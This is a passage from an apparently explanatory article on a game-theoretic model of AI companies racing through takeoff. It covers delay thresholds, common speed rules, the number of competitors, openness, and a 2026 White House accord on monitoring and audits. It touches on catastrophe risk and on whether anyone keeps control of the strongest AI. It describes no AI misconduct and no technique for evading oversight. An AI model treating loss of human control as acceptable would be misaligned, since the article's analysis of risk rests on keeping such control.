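Gan then asked how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total danger before a company would accept it. *λ* adds up over the takeoff to a total, *H*, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A rule that bound all three companies should accept any month that lowers *H* by more than 0.0025, because the only cost to the industry is getting its profits a month later. A racing company requires a reduction of about 0.083, which is 33 times as much:

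- 0.0025 is for the later profits.
- 0.005 is there because the company counts only a third of the danger it creates, so a delay has to do three times as much good before it seems worthwhile.
- 0.075 is there because a delay lowers its chance of beating the others to the commercial prize.

This contest is far from winner-take-all. A company that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three finish together. The winner ends up worth four times as much as each loser. By Gan's formulas, a company that delays alone loses about 3 per cent of its expected value if it delays for a month, about 15 per cent for six months and about 27 per cent for a year, before counting any gain in safety.

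Costs of that size are enough to keep all three companies racing. The table gives the main results.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
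| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research. The companies still finish because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, so it grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months. Companies that did almost no capability research for five years might not keep buying chips at that rate. The rule that adds a year is easier to imagine, and it still lowers the risk by 28 percentage points.

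It is hard to say how much of the racing comes from the contest, because the contest's share depends on whether it is removed first. Removing it first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If each company first has to count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33 per cent with the contest still in place, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, since a company that bears a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed. Gan reports that the contest's share averages about 65 per cent over the two orders.

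#### One careful company

Suppose one company alone cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent. Its rivals cut theirs from 50 per cent to 35, partly because they have one fewer serious competitor. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would bring. The other two companies can still cause a disaster, which would harm everyone, including the careful company. The careful company's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 per cent.

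The company gets little for what it gives up, but a difference of 18 percentage points matters a lot to everyone else. This restraint is also extreme, much closer to leaving the race than to Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks. If all three promised to keep to the slow pace, the promise would not hold without enforcement, because each would still gain by quietly speeding up.

Helping the more careful company win does not always make the world safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. In this model, subsidising a much more careful developer often makes the world safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm. A government would therefore need to know how much more careful its chosen developer was, and every developer has a reason to exaggerate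 how careful it is.

#### More companies, and no secrets

In Gan's model, a race between two companies instead of three takes about 28 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With four or five, the companies put all the computing power they can into capability research and finish in under 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 per cent.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed. They also found a critical number of companies above which companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. With fewer companies, each can expect to gain by achieving AGI. This resembles Tan's suicide region, except that here mergers could bring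 the industry back below the critical number. They list consolidation, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project as policies that could help in some circumstances.

In Gan's model, openness could slow companies to the same pace as a common rule would. If every company published its discoveries immediately, they would all be working on one shared AI, and none could get ahead. Each contribution would bring everyone's finishing date forward equally, so no company would have a private gain from speed to weigh against the shared danger.

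Bostrom feared that openness would make races too close for the leader to pause, but he assumed that companies could still beat each other with more computing power or better data. Gan rules out getting ahead, but admits that publication does not achieve this in practice. Companies publish late, keep some research to themselves, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. Partial openness could therefore produce the close race Bostrom feared while still leaving companies a reason to race.

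### What the White House Accord would change

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. They also promised to use an independent outside auditor and to set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

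Gan concluded that auditing will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before. This result is nearly built into the model, which doesn't link audits to a company's speed. A real auditor who found something alarming might well cause a delay.

Suppose audits improved safety alone, leading every company to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5 to 25 per cent. The companies would feel safer and race harder, raising their spending on capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, slightly better than one company's near-total restraint achieves. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 per cent.

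If the audits instead made safety research 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall to 63 per cent with the companies at their old speed. But the companies would speed up, which would bring the risk back to 66 per cent. On these figures, the accord could save many lives in expectation without slowing anybody down, provided that it changed how companies spend their computing power, but it does not require them to change this.

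### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 75 per cent, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, from a worked example in *How to Pace the US Frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. In the example, there are three leading companies, takeoff takes 18 months at full speed, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. The example also includes a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which would lower the chance to about 40 per cent. Gan used the 40 per cent to work out how much safety researchers would learn from a year's pause, although the AI Futures Project was describing regulation rather than a pause.

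Gan also assumed that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the model isn't evidence that companies race that fast. If the contest were half as strong, the race would take 29 months, with a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it were twice as strong, the race would take under 15 months, with an 81 per cent chance.

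If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a rule common to all the companies lowers it to about 4 per cent. Racing is still worse, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. On average, the contest then explains less than half of the gap, and the danger that companies impose on each other explains more. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest fits the assumed race, because discounting and the danger that companies don't count are enough to push them past that speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for the danger from AI. Those estimates are not conditional on a rapid takeoff, so the comparison is rough, but the main calculation may not fit the views of many researchers.

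The most important assumption is how much safety researchers learn in a month. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only expose the world to dangerous AI for longer, so there would be no reason to slow even under a common rule. If they learned three-quarters as much as Gan assumes, racing companies would put all the computing power they could into capability research and face a risk of 89 per cent. People who disagree about how much safety research can gain from extra time before stronger systems exist will therefore disagree about nearly every result in the model. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, which is true only if somebody still controls the strongest AI.

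The length of takeoff matters too. If takeoff would last 36 months at full speed, the common rule stretches it to 84 and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4 per cent. But if it would last less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes it stable for all three companies to put half their computing power into capability research. A short takeoff has the same danger in less time, so each extra month with a dangerous AI does more harm and a delay is worth less. With a nine-month takeoff, a company whose rivals put in half would be better off either almost stopping or going as fast as it could.

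Gan also kept the contest at its original strength instead of refitting it. With takeoffs of nine or twelve months, the companies race as fast as they can, and the chance of catastrophe is 77 to 79 per cent. Nine months, the shortest takeoff in these checks, is still far longer than the days or weeks that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind.
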